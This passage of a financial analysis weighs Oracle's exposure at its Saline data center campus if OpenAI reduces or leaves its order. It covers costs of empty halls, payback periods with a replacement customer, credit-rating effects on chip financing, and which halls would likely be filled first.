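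The effect of a cut at Saline would depend on whether Oracle had already bought the chips. An empty campus would cost Oracle about $1.5 billion a year in rent and fixed electricity charges, or roughly $0.5 billion per hall. Equipment for one hall costs $10–13 billion. If OpenAI reduced its order before Oracle bought the chips, Oracle could leave the last hall empty and lose far less than it would by filling it with unneeded machines. Oracle would have some reason to cut in New Mexico or Wisconsin instead, since Saline already has an approved power supply, but it has lease obligations at every campus.

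If OpenAI left after the chips were installed, Oracle would try to find another customer. If the new customer paid 20% less than OpenAI's average price, Saline would bring in about $10.5 billion a year, and Oracle would need three to four and a half years to recover the full price of the machines, instead of about three. If the customer paid 20% more, which is the price increase Oracle reported on its older chips, Oracle would need closer to two and a half years.

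A smooth switch from OpenAI to another customer would barely affect the bondholders, DTE or the township, because their agreements are with Oracle or its landlord. The campus would still add a gigawatt to the country's computing supply, but OpenAI would lose that capacity.

A further fall in Oracle's credit rating would affect financing for the chips more than for the buildings. If Oracle paid one percentage point more to borrow the whole cost of Saline's equipment, the extra interest would be $300–400 million a year, a small part of the $13.2 billion the campus might earn. The greater risk is that lenders and vendors would stop offering enough money at any reasonable price. Oracle might also have to replace its guarantee to DTE with a letter of credit, which would use up some of the credit its banks will provide.

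Oracle would then have to choose which halls to fill. It would probably finish Shackelford County first, because racks are already arriving there, and Saline's first hall soon after. The second and third halls are at greater risk of delay, since Oracle may not need to pay for most of their equipment until 2028. Related Digital could complete them on schedule, but they might stand empty until Oracle could pay for the chips.
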